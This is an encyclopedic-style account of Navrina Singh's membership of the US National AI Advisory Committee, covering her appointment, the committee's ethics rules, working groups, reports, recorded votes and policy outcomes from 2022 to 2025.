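# Navrina Singh's service on the US National AI Advisory Committee

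## The committee and Singh's appointment in April 2022

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, an American company that sells software for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce appointed her to the first National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal panel of 27 outside experts. NAIAC advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI activity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the committee.

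Singh is an engineer by training, with a first degree from India, a master's from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and an MBA from the University of Southern California. She worked at the chip maker Qualcomm and at Microsoft before founding Credo AI in 2020. The company sells an AI governance platform, which organisations use to record their AI systems, assess the risks and document compliance. Her biography in the committee's first-year report, NAIAC (2023), also lists a seat on the board of the Mozilla Foundation and work on AI policy for the World Economic Forum. Companies have more reason to buy governance software when governments expect them to show how they control their AI, so Singh joined the committee with a business interest in part of what it would discuss. Many other members also had business interests in the committee's work, and federal ethics law has rules for such interests.

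### From the 2020 Act to the appointments

Congress ordered the committee's creation in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section required the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee in consultation with the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce alone appoints the members, after seeking recommendations from Congress, industry, non-profit organisations, scientists, and the defence and law enforcement communities. Singh was therefore appointed by Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, and not by the President, whom the committee advises.

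The Act set a one-year deadline for the committee's first report, but the U.S. Department of Commerce did not announce the committee or start recruiting for it until September 2021. The report was already more than three months overdue when the committee got its first members.

The Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) appeared on 8 September and invited nominations until 25 October. Each letter had to state the candidate's field of eminence, and anyone nominating someone else had to confirm that the person agreed. According to NAIAC, 487 nominations arrived by the deadline. That is about eighteen for every committee seat, but the count seems to include nominations for a separate law enforcement subcommittee covered by the same call, so the odds were probably a little better. The chosen nominees then went through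 a security and conflict-of-interest review.

The Department of Commerce announced the committee's 27 members on 14 April 2022, according to the date on NIST's release, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The release attributes the nominations to "the public" and does not identify who nominated Singh or any other member.

### Thirteen subjects and no power to decide

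The Act lists thirteen subjects for the committee's advice. Five of them concern the running of the National AI Initiative, the federal programme of AI research and coordination that the same Act created: its progress, its management, its strategic plan, the balance of its funding, and whether it needs updating. The others range more widely:

- American competitiveness in AI, including the scale of public investment
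- the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence"
- the workforce, from job losses to training
- the use of the Initiative's resources in government operations such as health care, cybersecurity and disaster recovery
- whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues
- cooperation with allies on research, standards and compatible regulation
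- accountability and legal rights, including oversight of AI systems by "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches"
- opportunities for different regions of the country

Accountability is the subject closest to Credo AI's business, since a company that records its AI risks on a governance platform is practising a form of non-regulatory oversight. The Act also required the committee's chair to set up a separate Law Enforcement Subcommittee to advise on police use of AI, covering bias and facial recognition, data security, adoption, and legal standards. Its members did not take their seats until April 2023.

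The committee functions "solely as an advisory body" under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, which a Commerce official signed in September 2021. The Act does not require the President or the Initiative Office to follow the committee's advice or respond to it. The committee's formal reports go to the President and ten congressional committees through the Secretary of Commerce.

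The charter also required a NIST employee, the designated federal officer, to call or approve every meeting, approve the agenda, and attend. The officer could adjourn a meeting in the public interest. NIST expected to spend about $300,000 a year on the committee's operations, plus the time of one and a half staff. Smaller groups of members could draft texts, but only the full committee could adopt and submit a recommendation. Singh, like every other member, could help draft texts and had one vote.

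### The conditions of membership

Members served three-year terms and could serve two in a row at the Secretary's discretion, after which they had to sit out a year. They had to be US citizens and received travel expenses but no pay. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), a renewal issued well after Singh's appointment, capped the committee at 35 members and allowed one- or two-year appointments to stagger the terms.

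Singh and her colleagues served as special government employees, the legal status of outside experts who work for the government part-time. The usual ceiling is 130 days in any year. Advisory committees can also have "representatives", who speak for an industry, a union or some other group. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2025) draws the contrast bluntly: special government employees exercise their own best judgement on behalf of the government, while the department expects representatives to "represent a particular bias". Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, made the same point at a public event at Brookings (2023), where she said that members worked for organisations in the field but held their appointments as individuals. Formally, then, the seat was Singh's and not Credo AI's. (The first-year report attributes the special government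 employee rule to the Act. It actually comes from the charter.)

Federal ethics law applies to anyone with this status, paid or unpaid, throughout the term, even on days without committee work. Before appointment, each candidate certified that he or she was not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent and filed a financial disclosure statement. The lobbying bar applied only to members themselves, so their companies could still employ lobbyists. Under the 2024 charter, the annual disclosure form is confidential, so outsiders cannot look up what a member reported.

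The recusal rule is the most complicated of these, and the most important for a company founder. Members had to stay out of deliberation and voting on any matter in which they, a spouse, a minor child or a business partner had a financial interest. The rule also covered the financial interests of any organisation they served as an officer, director or employee, so Credo AI's interests counted as Singh's because she ran the company.

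How much this restricted her depends on the kind of matter. The rule applies to a contract or grant for a named company, but not to broad policy that affects a large and diverse group of people. Matters that focus on an identifiable class, such as one industry, are more difficult. An exception lets advisory committee members take part in these if their only conflict arises from their job and the matter would not affect them or their employer differently from the rest of the class. But the exception does not cover stock in the employer, and founders normally own a good deal of it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2021), the edition closest to Singh's appointment, lists an exemption for small shareholdings, but only in publicly traded companies, and Credo AI was private. It adds that advisory committee members can get a waiver "in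 most cases".

If the committee had considered advising every federal agency to buy AI governance software, that would probably have counted as a matter about one industry, and a founder with stock in such a company would have needed a waiver or had to step aside. A general call for agencies to manage the risks of AI would probably have required neither, even though it might eventually bring the same company customers. Neither of the department's guides discusses individual members, so they don't show whether Singh needed a waiver or had one.

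Conflicts also affected the quorum, which the charter set at a simple majority of members without a conflict on the matter at hand. With 27 members and no conflicts, the quorum was 14. If all 12 members from companies had stepped aside, it would have been eight of the remaining 15.

The last condition was that members could not mention NAIAC in their own public statements without a disclaimer that the views were theirs and not those of the committee, NIST, the Commerce Department, the President or several other federal bodies. *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a joint statement that four members published in April 2023, opens with a disclaimer that they spoke as individual members and not for the committee. The ethics rules are more lenient about biographies. Members may give the title as part of general biographical data, but may not use it for private gain or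 to imply government endorsement. A line in a conference biography is therefore fine, but company marketing that draws on the membership is more doubtful, which matters for how Credo AI publicised the seat.

### The 27 members

The list in the U.S. Department of Commerce release breaks down as follows.

| Sector | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Parity, Salesforce, SAS Institute, Workday |
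| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, University of California, San Diego |
| Non-profit organisations | 6 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI, Markle Foundation, Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Trade unions | 1 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute |
| Trade associations | 1 | BSA: The Software Alliance |

Companies were the largest group but fell short of a majority, even counting the software industry's trade association. The chair, Vogel, came from the non-profit EqualAI, and the vice chair, James Manyika, came from Google. None of the appointees worked for a federal laboratory or a disability rights organisation, although the Act lists both among the perspectives to be represented. Membership fell to 26 in October 2022, when Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned to take a job in the Commerce Department.

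Most of the companies sold AI systems or the computing power to run them. Credo AI had a narrower business, helping other firms keep such systems under control, but Singh was not the only member with a commercial interest in tools for AI risk.

Liz O'Sullivan was in much the same position. The department's release lists O'Sullivan under Parity. By the time of the first-year report, O'Sullivan was co-founder and chief executive of Vera, which the report calls an "algorithmic risk platform", and NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) still lists that affiliation. O'Sullivan had earlier co-founded Arthur, a start-up that monitors AI models in use, and had also been an activist, as the first technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York and as a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

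Haniyeh Mahmoudian, by contrast, was the Global AI Ethicist at DataRobot, whose main product was a general platform for building and running AI models. Her work included planning how to add ethics features to the platform and leading a team that gave guidance on responsible AI. Because she was an employee and not a founder, the exception for interests that arise from a job would have applied to her more easily, unless she also held company stock.

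At least two of Singh's colleagues on the committee had similar expertise and a similar interest, which makes it hard to trace anything in the committee's output to her. A NAIAC text that favours risk assessment or documentation is weak evidence of her influence, because several of the academics and non-profit leaders also had their own reasons to support these practices.

### Singh's statement on her appointment

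Singh responded on 15 April, the day after the announcement, with a short post on her company's website. *Credo AI’s Founder and CEO Navrina Singh Appointed* (Singh, 2022) began with a remark by Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, about mitigating the risks of AI while making sure that all Americans benefit. Singh wrote that she could not agree more. She left out Graves's comments on national security and strategic competition with China, but welcomed the committee as a step towards American leadership in AI and in its ethical development.

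She called the appointment "an incredible honor, but more importantly a responsibility". She wrote that her career and her company were about AI meeting its potential "ethically and responsibly", and that this would also be part of the committee's charge. The post contains no policy proposal, as might be expected a day after the announcement. It treats the committee's task and Credo AI's mission as overlapping, which was probably sincere and also good for the company.

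NAIAC met for the first time on 4 May 2022, less than three weeks later. MeriTalk reported that the committee set up five working groups that day and that every member was to serve on two.

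## The first year: two working groups and the report of May 2023

Singh joined the working groups on Leadership in Trustworthy AI and International Cooperation, according to the lists that NAIAC published with its first report. She did not chair either group. Victoria Espinel, head of the trade association BSA, led the trustworthy AI group. Zoë Baird led the international group until she left the committee, and Keith Strier of the chip maker NVIDIA succeeded her. The other three groups dealt with research, the workforce and competitiveness. Vogel and Manyika, as the committee's chair and vice chair, sat on all five.

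The committee adopted NIST's definition of trustworthy AI as reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. The trustworthy AI group had 11 members and studied how agencies and companies could assess and govern their systems. The international group had ten members and looked for ways to align policy and standards with allies and to lower trade barriers. David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, was the only other ordinary member in both groups.

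The committee met at Stanford in October 2022 with outside experts invited by each group. Three researchers discussed bias and fairness in a session on trustworthy AI. In the international session, the European Union's digital envoy in San Francisco and Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution compared American and European privacy law. Members began discussing proposals in North Carolina in February 2023 and debated a full draft in public at the Commerce Department on 25 April.

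Four members, including Vogel, discussed the draft at Brookings the next day. Singh was not on the panel, and nobody mentioned her. Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services answered the question about international cooperation because he was a member of the working group on that subject. The final report is dated May 2023. NIST announced on 22 June, in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, that the committee had delivered it to the President.

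### Fourteen objectives and 24 actions

The report has four themes, each divided into objectives and then into recommended actions.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Did Singh sit on the group of that name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 | No |
| Workforce | 2 | 6 | No |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Yes |

On this count, 15 of the 24 actions fall under Singh's two themes, but that probably overstates her groups' share. The competitiveness group, which studied how the government organises its own AI work, has no theme of its own, and seven of the ten trustworthy AI actions are about that subject. This leaves eight actions that clearly match the work of Singh's groups.

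Even those eight can't be credited to her, because the committee presented the whole report as its consensus and did not say who drafted which part. It added that the text did not necessarily reflect the complete opinion of any member or their organisation.

The actions outside her themes include a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, a university to train technologists for the civil service, and easier immigration for AI specialists.

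### Trustworthy AI in government and business

The report first recommended that the White House encourage agencies to adopt the AI Risk Management Framework or something similar. NIST had published the framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. The committee proposed an executive order directing at least three agencies to try the framework and report within a year on the benefits, the difficulties and the prospects for wider use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, or another suitable body would then review the results.

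The committee suggested encouraging companies to adopt the framework through training, shared best practices, procurement policy and conditions on federal funding. For example, it wrote that OMB could guide agencies to make sure their contractors had adopted the framework or a similar one. This would have had more force than the other measures, because firms would have had to comply to win federal contracts. It would also probably have brought business to companies like Credo AI. But the committee offered it only as an option and did not draft a rule.

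Singh had worked with the framework outside the committee. A NIST reading list names her as moderator of a panel on the framework's "Measure" function, which covers analysing and tracking risks. This is weak evidence that she shaped the recommendation, since Vogel said at Brookings that NIST had invited all of the members into its process. Vogel attributed the committee's support to the way NIST had published each draft for comment. Of the members, Espinel has the clearest public link to the recommendation, because she argued for wider adoption of the framework in her individual statement in the report.

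The seven actions on the government's own organisation began with filling empty posts. For most of its first year, the committee had been advising the National AI Initiative Office, which had had no director since August 2022. The office had usually run on the equivalent of three full-time staff on loan from elsewhere. The committee asked for a director and at least six permanent staff. It also asked for more money for NIST's AI work, because Congress had not fully funded the spending it authorised under the 2020 Act.

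The committee also proposed a new post, the Chief Responsible AI Officer. The President would create it by executive order and place it in OMB, the Initiative Office or a similar body. The officer would make sure that agencies applied the government's principles for trustworthy AI and would coordinate their strategies. The committee wanted an Emerging Technology Council above this officer. The council, possibly led by the Vice President, would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security.

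Each agency would have a senior official for AI, with the authority to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate at all. The committee supported its case with figures from a Stanford study co-written by Daniel Ho, who sat on both the competitiveness and trustworthy AI groups. Of 40 major agencies, 36 had not published the AI plan that a 2019 executive order required of agencies with regulatory powers. Of 23 large agencies known to use AI, 13 had not published an inventory of their uses. The text draws on Ho's own research here, but nothing comparable connects Singh to any of the actions.

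The committee also addressed small and medium-sized organisations, few of which can afford a department for trustworthy AI. It proposed a task force of four agencies, including NIST and the Small Business Administration, to set up a joint public-private body. Government, philanthropy and industry would fund the body for several years. The body would develop and test practical methods for building and assessing AI, train people to use them, and release everything free under open licences.

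The committee wrote that commercial considerations should not guide this body's work. A company that sells governance software might have mixed feelings about a public body offering free assessment tools, although Credo AI aimed at larger enterprises and might have lost little business. Either way, the proposal is some evidence against the idea that the report simply served Singh's own industry.

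The last action on trustworthy AI was about enforcing existing civil rights law. People who suspect that an algorithm has discriminated against them, and even the agencies that investigate, often cannot see what data a company used or how its system works. The committee supported at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department, whose programme on AI and civil rights then listed one attorney. It also asked whether civil investigative demands, which compel a company to hand over information, would help, but it did not recommend that Congress grant the power to issue them.

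### The framework abroad and a research institute

The work of Singh's two groups overlapped most in the proposal to promote the NIST framework abroad. The committee wanted the government to pay for official translations, workshops at international institutions and technical help for foreign governments. NIST had done something similar with its earlier cybersecurity framework.

The committee expected the framework to become a "common language" for AI risk. The European Union was then working on its AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk, and the committee thought that shared methods would help regulators cooperate and make it easier for American companies to comply with foreign rules. Singh and Danks were the two ordinary members best placed to connect the subjects, but the report does not identify either as the proposal's source.

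The most expensive international proposal was a Multilateral AI Research Institute. The National Science Foundation would lead it, and the State Department would handle the diplomacy. It would have a physical centre in the United States and link laboratories and universities in allied countries, with founding members such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The committee asked Congress for at least $60 million over five years, but thought the foundation could start without a new law.

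The committee cited two earlier sources for the idea, a Stanford paper and the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a previous federal panel. Yll Bajraktari, a member of the international group, had been that commission's executive director, so he is more likely than Singh to have brought the idea to the committee.

The remaining international actions were:

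- more agreements with allies, and possibly AI summits, with particular attention to the Global South and the Asia-Pacific region
- a coalition of countries using AI for climate work, led by the State Department and the government's ocean and weather agency
- more money for the State Department's new technology offices to hire and train staff

### Four members ask for more

Singh did not add a personal statement to the report, but ten of the 26 members did, six of them alone and four together. Most of the statements were friendly. For example, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote about the need to measure AI systems, and Paula Goldman of Salesforce called for guardrails on generative AI.

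The joint statement, by Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, was more critical. The four were pleased with many of the recommendations but thought them too tactical. They had wanted the committee to base all its work on a framework of rights, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. The Blueprint's principles include protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. The report cites the Blueprint several times, but the four called this "insufficient".

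They wanted the United States to put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns". They thought Congress would have to pass laws, starting with basic data privacy, because executive orders and agency action could not do this alone. They also wanted public-interest audits of AI systems, ways for people to get redress, and protections for workers whom algorithms hire, monitor or fire.

At Brookings, an audience member asked whether the committee had discussed repealing Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from much liability for what their users post. Vogel answered that it had not, because its audience was the President and the matter was legislative. That does not fully explain the omission, since the committee had asked Congress to fund several programmes and to pass a law formally authorising the research institute. It was evidently much less willing to address Congress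 about new duties for companies than about money and institutions.

All four dissenters shared a working group with Singh. Haven and O'Sullivan were in the trustworthy AI group, and Ballantyne and Pasquale were in the international one. Singh must have been able to hear their case. She didn't sign their statement, but neither did 21 other members, so this doesn't show that she opposed it. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the split either, since O'Sullivan signed while running a company in much the same business as Credo AI.

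### Complaints about openness

The sharpest outside criticism came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, or CAIDP, a non-profit in Washington that campaigns for AI rules based on democratic values. On 28 October 2022 it wrote to the committee that it was breaking the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that requires such panels to meet openly and publish their papers. CAIDP made four demands:

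- publish every document prepared for the members
- give the public a meaningful part in the work
- set up the Law Enforcement Subcommittee
- justify hiring a contractor to write the report, or have the members write it themselves

CAIDP also complained that the public had submitted more than 20 questions at one open meeting and the committee had answered none.

The contractor in the complaint was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation. In July 2022 NIST announced that it would give the institute a contract without competitive bidding. The institute's tasks included attending working group meetings, doing research, and drafting reports with the committee's "advice and recommendations". The committee would review and approve the outline, the interim report and the final text.

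CAIDP was therefore right that NIST had assigned the drafting to a contractor, though the members kept the final decision. It is unclear how much the institute wrote. The committee credited its five working groups with developing the content and did not mention the institute in the report. This makes Singh's contribution even harder to identify, because some of the wording may not have come from any member.

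CAIDP had asked for a formal response by 11 November. Its record of the dispute lists no formal reply from the committee or NIST, but notes one practical result: the four public comments for the October meeting appeared online after the letter. In a second letter, dated 3 March (CAIDP, 2023), the organisation wrote that its concerns remained and asked again for a chance to comment on the draft. It pointed to a federal task force on AI research resources, which had published an interim report, taken written comments for five weeks and held a listening session.

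The committee did not follow that example. It released its draft around the time of the April meeting, and the day after the meeting Vogel described the remaining work as copy edits, so the public had almost no chance to change the recommendations. It did take written comments on its work in general, and had counted 51 by March 2023. Members joined its Law Enforcement Subcommittee in April.

CAIDP's allegation that the committee broke the law is its own interpretation, but its complaint about participation was well founded, and some members shared it. Haven and colleagues wrote that the members held a range of views and that the public deserved to see and assess the differences. They asked for much more public debate over the next two years. In the second year the committee met in public nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two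 Insights Report* (2024), which does not mention the criticism as a reason. Records are still hard to get, because NIST's list of archived documents, *NAIAC* (2025), leaves out agendas and minutes, which have to be requested in writing from the committee's staff.

Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, was more worried about speed. Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership on the technology* (2023) reported that at the April meeting she asked for ways to prevent harm "in the immediate – like this week, next month". The committee planned to work on shorter time frames and replaced its five groups with nine focus areas, including generative AI, procurement and "Rights-Respecting AI". International work continued as one of the nine. Singh later co-chaired the group on international collaboration with Espinel, according to NAIAC's *National AI Advisory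 Committee* (2025).

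## Later recommendations, recorded votes and the end of the term, 2023 to 2026

After Raimondo asked for faster advice, the committee began publishing short documents, each on a single subject. It used recommendations to advise the government to act, findings to report what it had learned, and statements to declare a position. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) describes the aim as "timely and targeted responses" to a fast-changing field. NIST lists 19 recommendation documents dated between August 2023 and September 2024, ten of them from 2023.

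At least two of the 2024 documents in the new format end with a list of the members who worked on them. Singh is not on either list.

### Singh as co-chair for international work

By February 2024 the nine focus areas had become five working groups. NAIAC's list for April 2024 shows Singh in only one group, International Collaboration, which she co-chaired with Victoria Espinel. The other members were David Danks, Keith Strier and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The Year Two report does not give the membership of the earlier focus areas, so it is unclear which of them she joined in 2023 or when she became co-chair.

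Singh did not belong to the Safety, Trust, and Rights group, the nearest successor to the trustworthy AI group of her first year. The group's plans for 2024 included tools for holding AI systems accountable, "such as through software, audits and impact assessments", which is close to what Credo AI sells. Singh may have stayed out to avoid a conflict of interest or because she preferred the international work. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company was in much the same business, joined the group.

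The international group planned to work on AI standards with allies, police use of AI in other countries, help for emerging economies, and the use of AI by humanitarian organisations such as the Red Cross. Little of this became formal advice. Only one of the 19 recommendation titles is about international policy, and it dates from August 2023. In that document, the committee asked the government to make sure that global AI summits included emerging economies, or to approach those countries directly if no such summit was possible. As co-chair, Singh presumably helped choose the group's later subjects, but the published plans do not separate her part from Espinel's.

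### Advice on buying AI

Procurement was probably the subject that mattered most directly to Credo AI's business. NAIAC's *AI's Procurement Challenge* (October 2023) advised every federal agency to make AI procurement a priority and to include it in the plans that agencies must prepare before each presidential term.

The committee gave two main reasons. First, the government was buying AI under purchasing rules that date from 1984 and make it hard to change a contract as a project develops. It had spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022, about two and a half times as much as in 2017. Second, many procurement officials knew too little about AI to specify what they needed or to recognise misleading claims by sellers.

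Most of the document describes techniques that agencies could choose from. An agency could set objectives, such as reducing bias, and let each bidder propose how to meet them. It could test a product in the setting where staff would use it, since a system that works well in one place may fail in another. It could also split a large purchase into smaller contracts to avoid depending on one supplier.

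The committee suggested that a supplier could work with "a third-party Responsible AI expert" to monitor and evaluate its system, which might have brought work to a company like Credo AI. But the committee wrote that no agency had to adopt every technique it suggested, and it did not repeat its first-year idea of guiding agencies to check that contractors had adopted the NIST framework. The document names no contributors, so it doesn't show whether Singh wrote any of it.

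The second document, NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024), is dated May and came out in June. In it, the committee asked for at least three civilian agencies to receive "other transaction authority", which allows an agency to make agreements outside the standard purchasing rules. The Defense Department already had this power and typically awarded AI prototype agreements in 30 to 60 days under one of its programmes.

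Such agreements can escape rules that protect taxpayers, so the committee attached the condition that each agency run a procurement innovation lab, with its own staff, to record and share what worked. The contributors were two professors, Daniel Ho and Fred Oswald, and the head of a non-profit, Trooper Sanders. Singh's absence from this group is fairly good evidence that she was not a main author of the committee's most detailed work on procurement.

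### Generative AI, incidents and safety

The committee published five recommendations in October 2023. One, on generative AI "away from the frontier", concerned models that are less advanced than the leading ones but more widely available, including those whose weights anyone can download. The committee thought the government needed a clear understanding of their risks too. It wanted officials to encourage companies to assess the risks voluntarily where access to a system was fairly restricted, and to work with a range of outside groups on the assessments where access was unrestricted.

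Another October recommendation, again on the AI Risk Management Framework, was that agencies using it should define algorithmic discrimination within their own fields, acquire the technical skill to enforce the law against it, and make sure that AI could not violate civil rights. This partly supplied the rights-based approach that Janet Haven and three other members had found lacking in the first report.

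In November the committee proposed a pilot system for reporting "adverse events". Developers, organisations using AI and ordinary users could report harm from an AI system already in use, much as doctors and patients report the side effects of drugs. The committee argued that nobody understood the emerging risks of advanced models well, which made them hard to regulate sensibly.

The committee also took a position on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In August 2023 it held a session with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn of this danger. In October it said that such arguments "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of the benefits. The committee did not deny the danger, and a finding from the same month lists catastrophic risks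 among the possible harms of AI, with the destabilisation of democracy as an example.

In December the committee recommended an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop ways of measuring and evaluating AI systems. NIST had already launched the institute in November, so the recommendation could have influenced how the institute worked but not the decision to create it. The Year Two report nonetheless lists the recommendation as having "now been implemented by the White House".

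After hearing from 15 experts in March, the committee explained in *AI Safety* (2024) what it wanted from the institute. It argued that safety depends on the people and organisations around a model as well as the model itself. A language model can work as designed and still help a criminal write convincing phishing messages. Yet one review had found that 86% of evaluations of generative AI assessed only what systems could do, not how people used them or how they affected society.

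The institute was therefore supposed to cover both near-term and long-term risks, and both simple decision systems and the most advanced models. The committee also asked for substantial research funding, partly because it considered the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative". Six members of the Safety, Trust, and Rights group contributed, including Haven, Ho and O'Sullivan, but Singh did not.

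### The meeting of 22 February 2024

NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 22 February give the clearest account of how the full committee turned a draft into advice. They record each member's vote on four texts from the Law Enforcement Subcommittee, which had approved all four unanimously. Subcommittee members presented each text, answered questions and agreed changes, and then Miriam Vogel called a vote by name.

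The first text was a roadmap for the subcommittee's work. It set out the ways in which police use AI and the legal and ethical questions that follow. The other three were recommendations on openness in federal law enforcement, and two of them concerned the inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI:

- **Commercial products.** Agencies could leave "common commercial products" out of their inventories. The subcommittee wanted this exception not to cover police tools that affect people's rights or safety, since ordinary commercial software increasingly includes powerful AI.
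- **Sensitive uses.** Agencies could also leave out "sensitive" law enforcement uses, with no standard test of what counted as sensitive. The exception would now apply only where disclosure would substantially undermine investigations or endanger someone. The agency's Chief AI Officer would have to approve each claim, and others would review it.
- **Use policies.** Federal police agencies would have to write and publish rules for their use of high-risk AI tools.

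| Text | Approve | Approve with edits | Recused | Absent or no response | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | 1 | 18 | 0 | 5 | Approve with edits |
| Commercial products | 7 | 11 | 1 | 5 | Approve |
| Sensitive uses | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 | Approve with edits |
| Use policies | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 | Approve with edits |

(Montgomery's name is missing from the last vote, which is why it adds up to 23 and not 24.)

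No member voted against any of the texts. "Approve with edits" seems to have meant accepting the changes agreed a few minutes earlier, because every member who voted on the sensitive uses and use policies texts chose it. Singh was one of seven members who approved the commercial products text without qualification, but the only recorded change to that text was to its title, so her vote is little evidence of disagreement.

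The discussion changed the texts more than the votes did. Reggie Townsend of SAS Institute worried that publishing more about sensitive tools might hinder police work. Subcommittee members replied that the inventories contain little detail. The two panels then replaced "external review" with "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the reviewing.

Danks pointed out that publishing a use policy for every high-risk tool conflicted with keeping some tools out of the public inventories. The members agreed, as a compromise, that agencies would write a policy for every such tool but publish it only if the tool belonged in the inventory. O'Sullivan got three more features added, on how agencies collect, keep and share data.

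The minutes attribute no question or proposal to Singh. This is weak evidence that she said nothing, since they credit many questions only to "members". She did not recuse herself from any of the four votes. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself from the vote on commercial products, and Ayanna Howard of Ohio State recused herself from the vote on sensitive uses. No reason was recorded for either recusal.

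These four votes are the clearest evidence of how Singh used her seat, but they are a small sample. The committee held 22 numbered meetings between May 2022 and September 2024. The procurement and safety documents of May 2024 record only that a quorum approved them, so they do not show how any member voted or whether Singh was present.

### What the Biden administration adopted

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. NAIAC later wrote in a summary of its own impact that the order had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". The Year Two report pairs the committee's proposals with sections of the order, but only some of the pairs match closely.

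The closest match between the committee's recommendations and the order is the Chief AI Officer. The committee had asked for a senior AI official in each agency, and the order required agencies to appoint one to coordinate their use of AI, promote innovation and manage risks. But the committee's procurement document of May 2024 notes that many agencies had given the title to their existing chief information officer, and it warns about adding new duties to demanding jobs.

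The order also created a White House AI Council, a narrower version of the council for all emerging technology that the committee had wanted. The committee had proposed a trial of the NIST framework, and it counted the order's instructions to several departments as the corresponding action. The international match was looser. The committee had requested a $60 million research institute, and the corresponding action was a general instruction to the Secretary of State to lead on AI abroad.

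Even a close match between the committee's recommendations and the order does not prove influence. The order came five months after the first-year report, and other people had been proposing similar things. On a shared computing resource for researchers, the order refers to the recommendations of the task force that designed the resource, not those of the committee. The Year Two report nevertheless quotes that line as evidence of the committee's success. A stronger example is the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that, according to the committee, cited the committee's work as a foundation. That would show that some legislators had used the committee's advice, but it would not connect Singh to any part of the bill.

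In March 2024 OMB followed the order with a memorandum on how agencies should use AI. The memorandum required agencies to assess the likely impact of any system that could affect people's rights or safety before using it. The committee saw this as an answer to the rights-based statement by Haven and her three colleagues.

### The change of administration

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI Council but did not end the Chief AI Officer positions. In April 2025 OMB replaced the March 2024 memorandum with one that again required agencies to appoint these officers, kept the inventories and required safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The idea of a senior AI official in each agency has therefore survived under two very different presidents, which is better evidence of its broad appeal than of who thought of it.

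The Safety Institute changed more. FedScoop reported that the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By March 2026 the centre had five focus areas, according to a NIST presentation (2026): the adoption of AI in the economy, support abroad for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. These do not include discrimination or the wider social effects of AI, which the committee had wanted the institute to study.

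On 28 January 2025, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the committee voted for a draft report to the new administration. FedScoop (2025) described the report as a list of ten priorities for Trump's second term, including the workforce, education, science, health, small business and law enforcement.

In the draft, NAIAC presented its advice as a continuation of Trump's first-term policies and repeatedly cited his executive orders. The members also wrote that he had signed the committee's founding Act in December 2019, but it became law in January 2021 (House Science Committee, 2026), over his veto.

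Much of the advice repeated what the committee had requested 20 months earlier: a fully staffed National AI Initiative Office, a task force for small organisations, promotion of the NIST framework abroad and the multilateral research institute. The repetition suggests that the Biden administration had not fully carried out these requests. The committee also wanted more money for the Safety Institute, whose budget was about $10 million. A newer idea was a shared system for testing AI models for government use, based on an existing programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies.

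The international proposals in the chapter on AI governance probably drew on the work of Singh and Espinel's group. These proposals included a network of centres to help countries with little access to AI, and repeated an earlier request to bring emerging economies into global summits. But the draft has no list of authors or record of individual votes, so Singh's part in it is unknown.

### The committee and Singh's seat after April 2025

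NAIAC's membership list, published in January 2025, gives Singh's term as April 2022 to April 2025, the same dates as the other 22 original members still serving. The terms of four newer members, whose appointments the U.S. Department of Commerce had announced in September 2024, were to run until September 2027. They were Beth Cobert, Angie Cooper, Christopher Howard and Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer.

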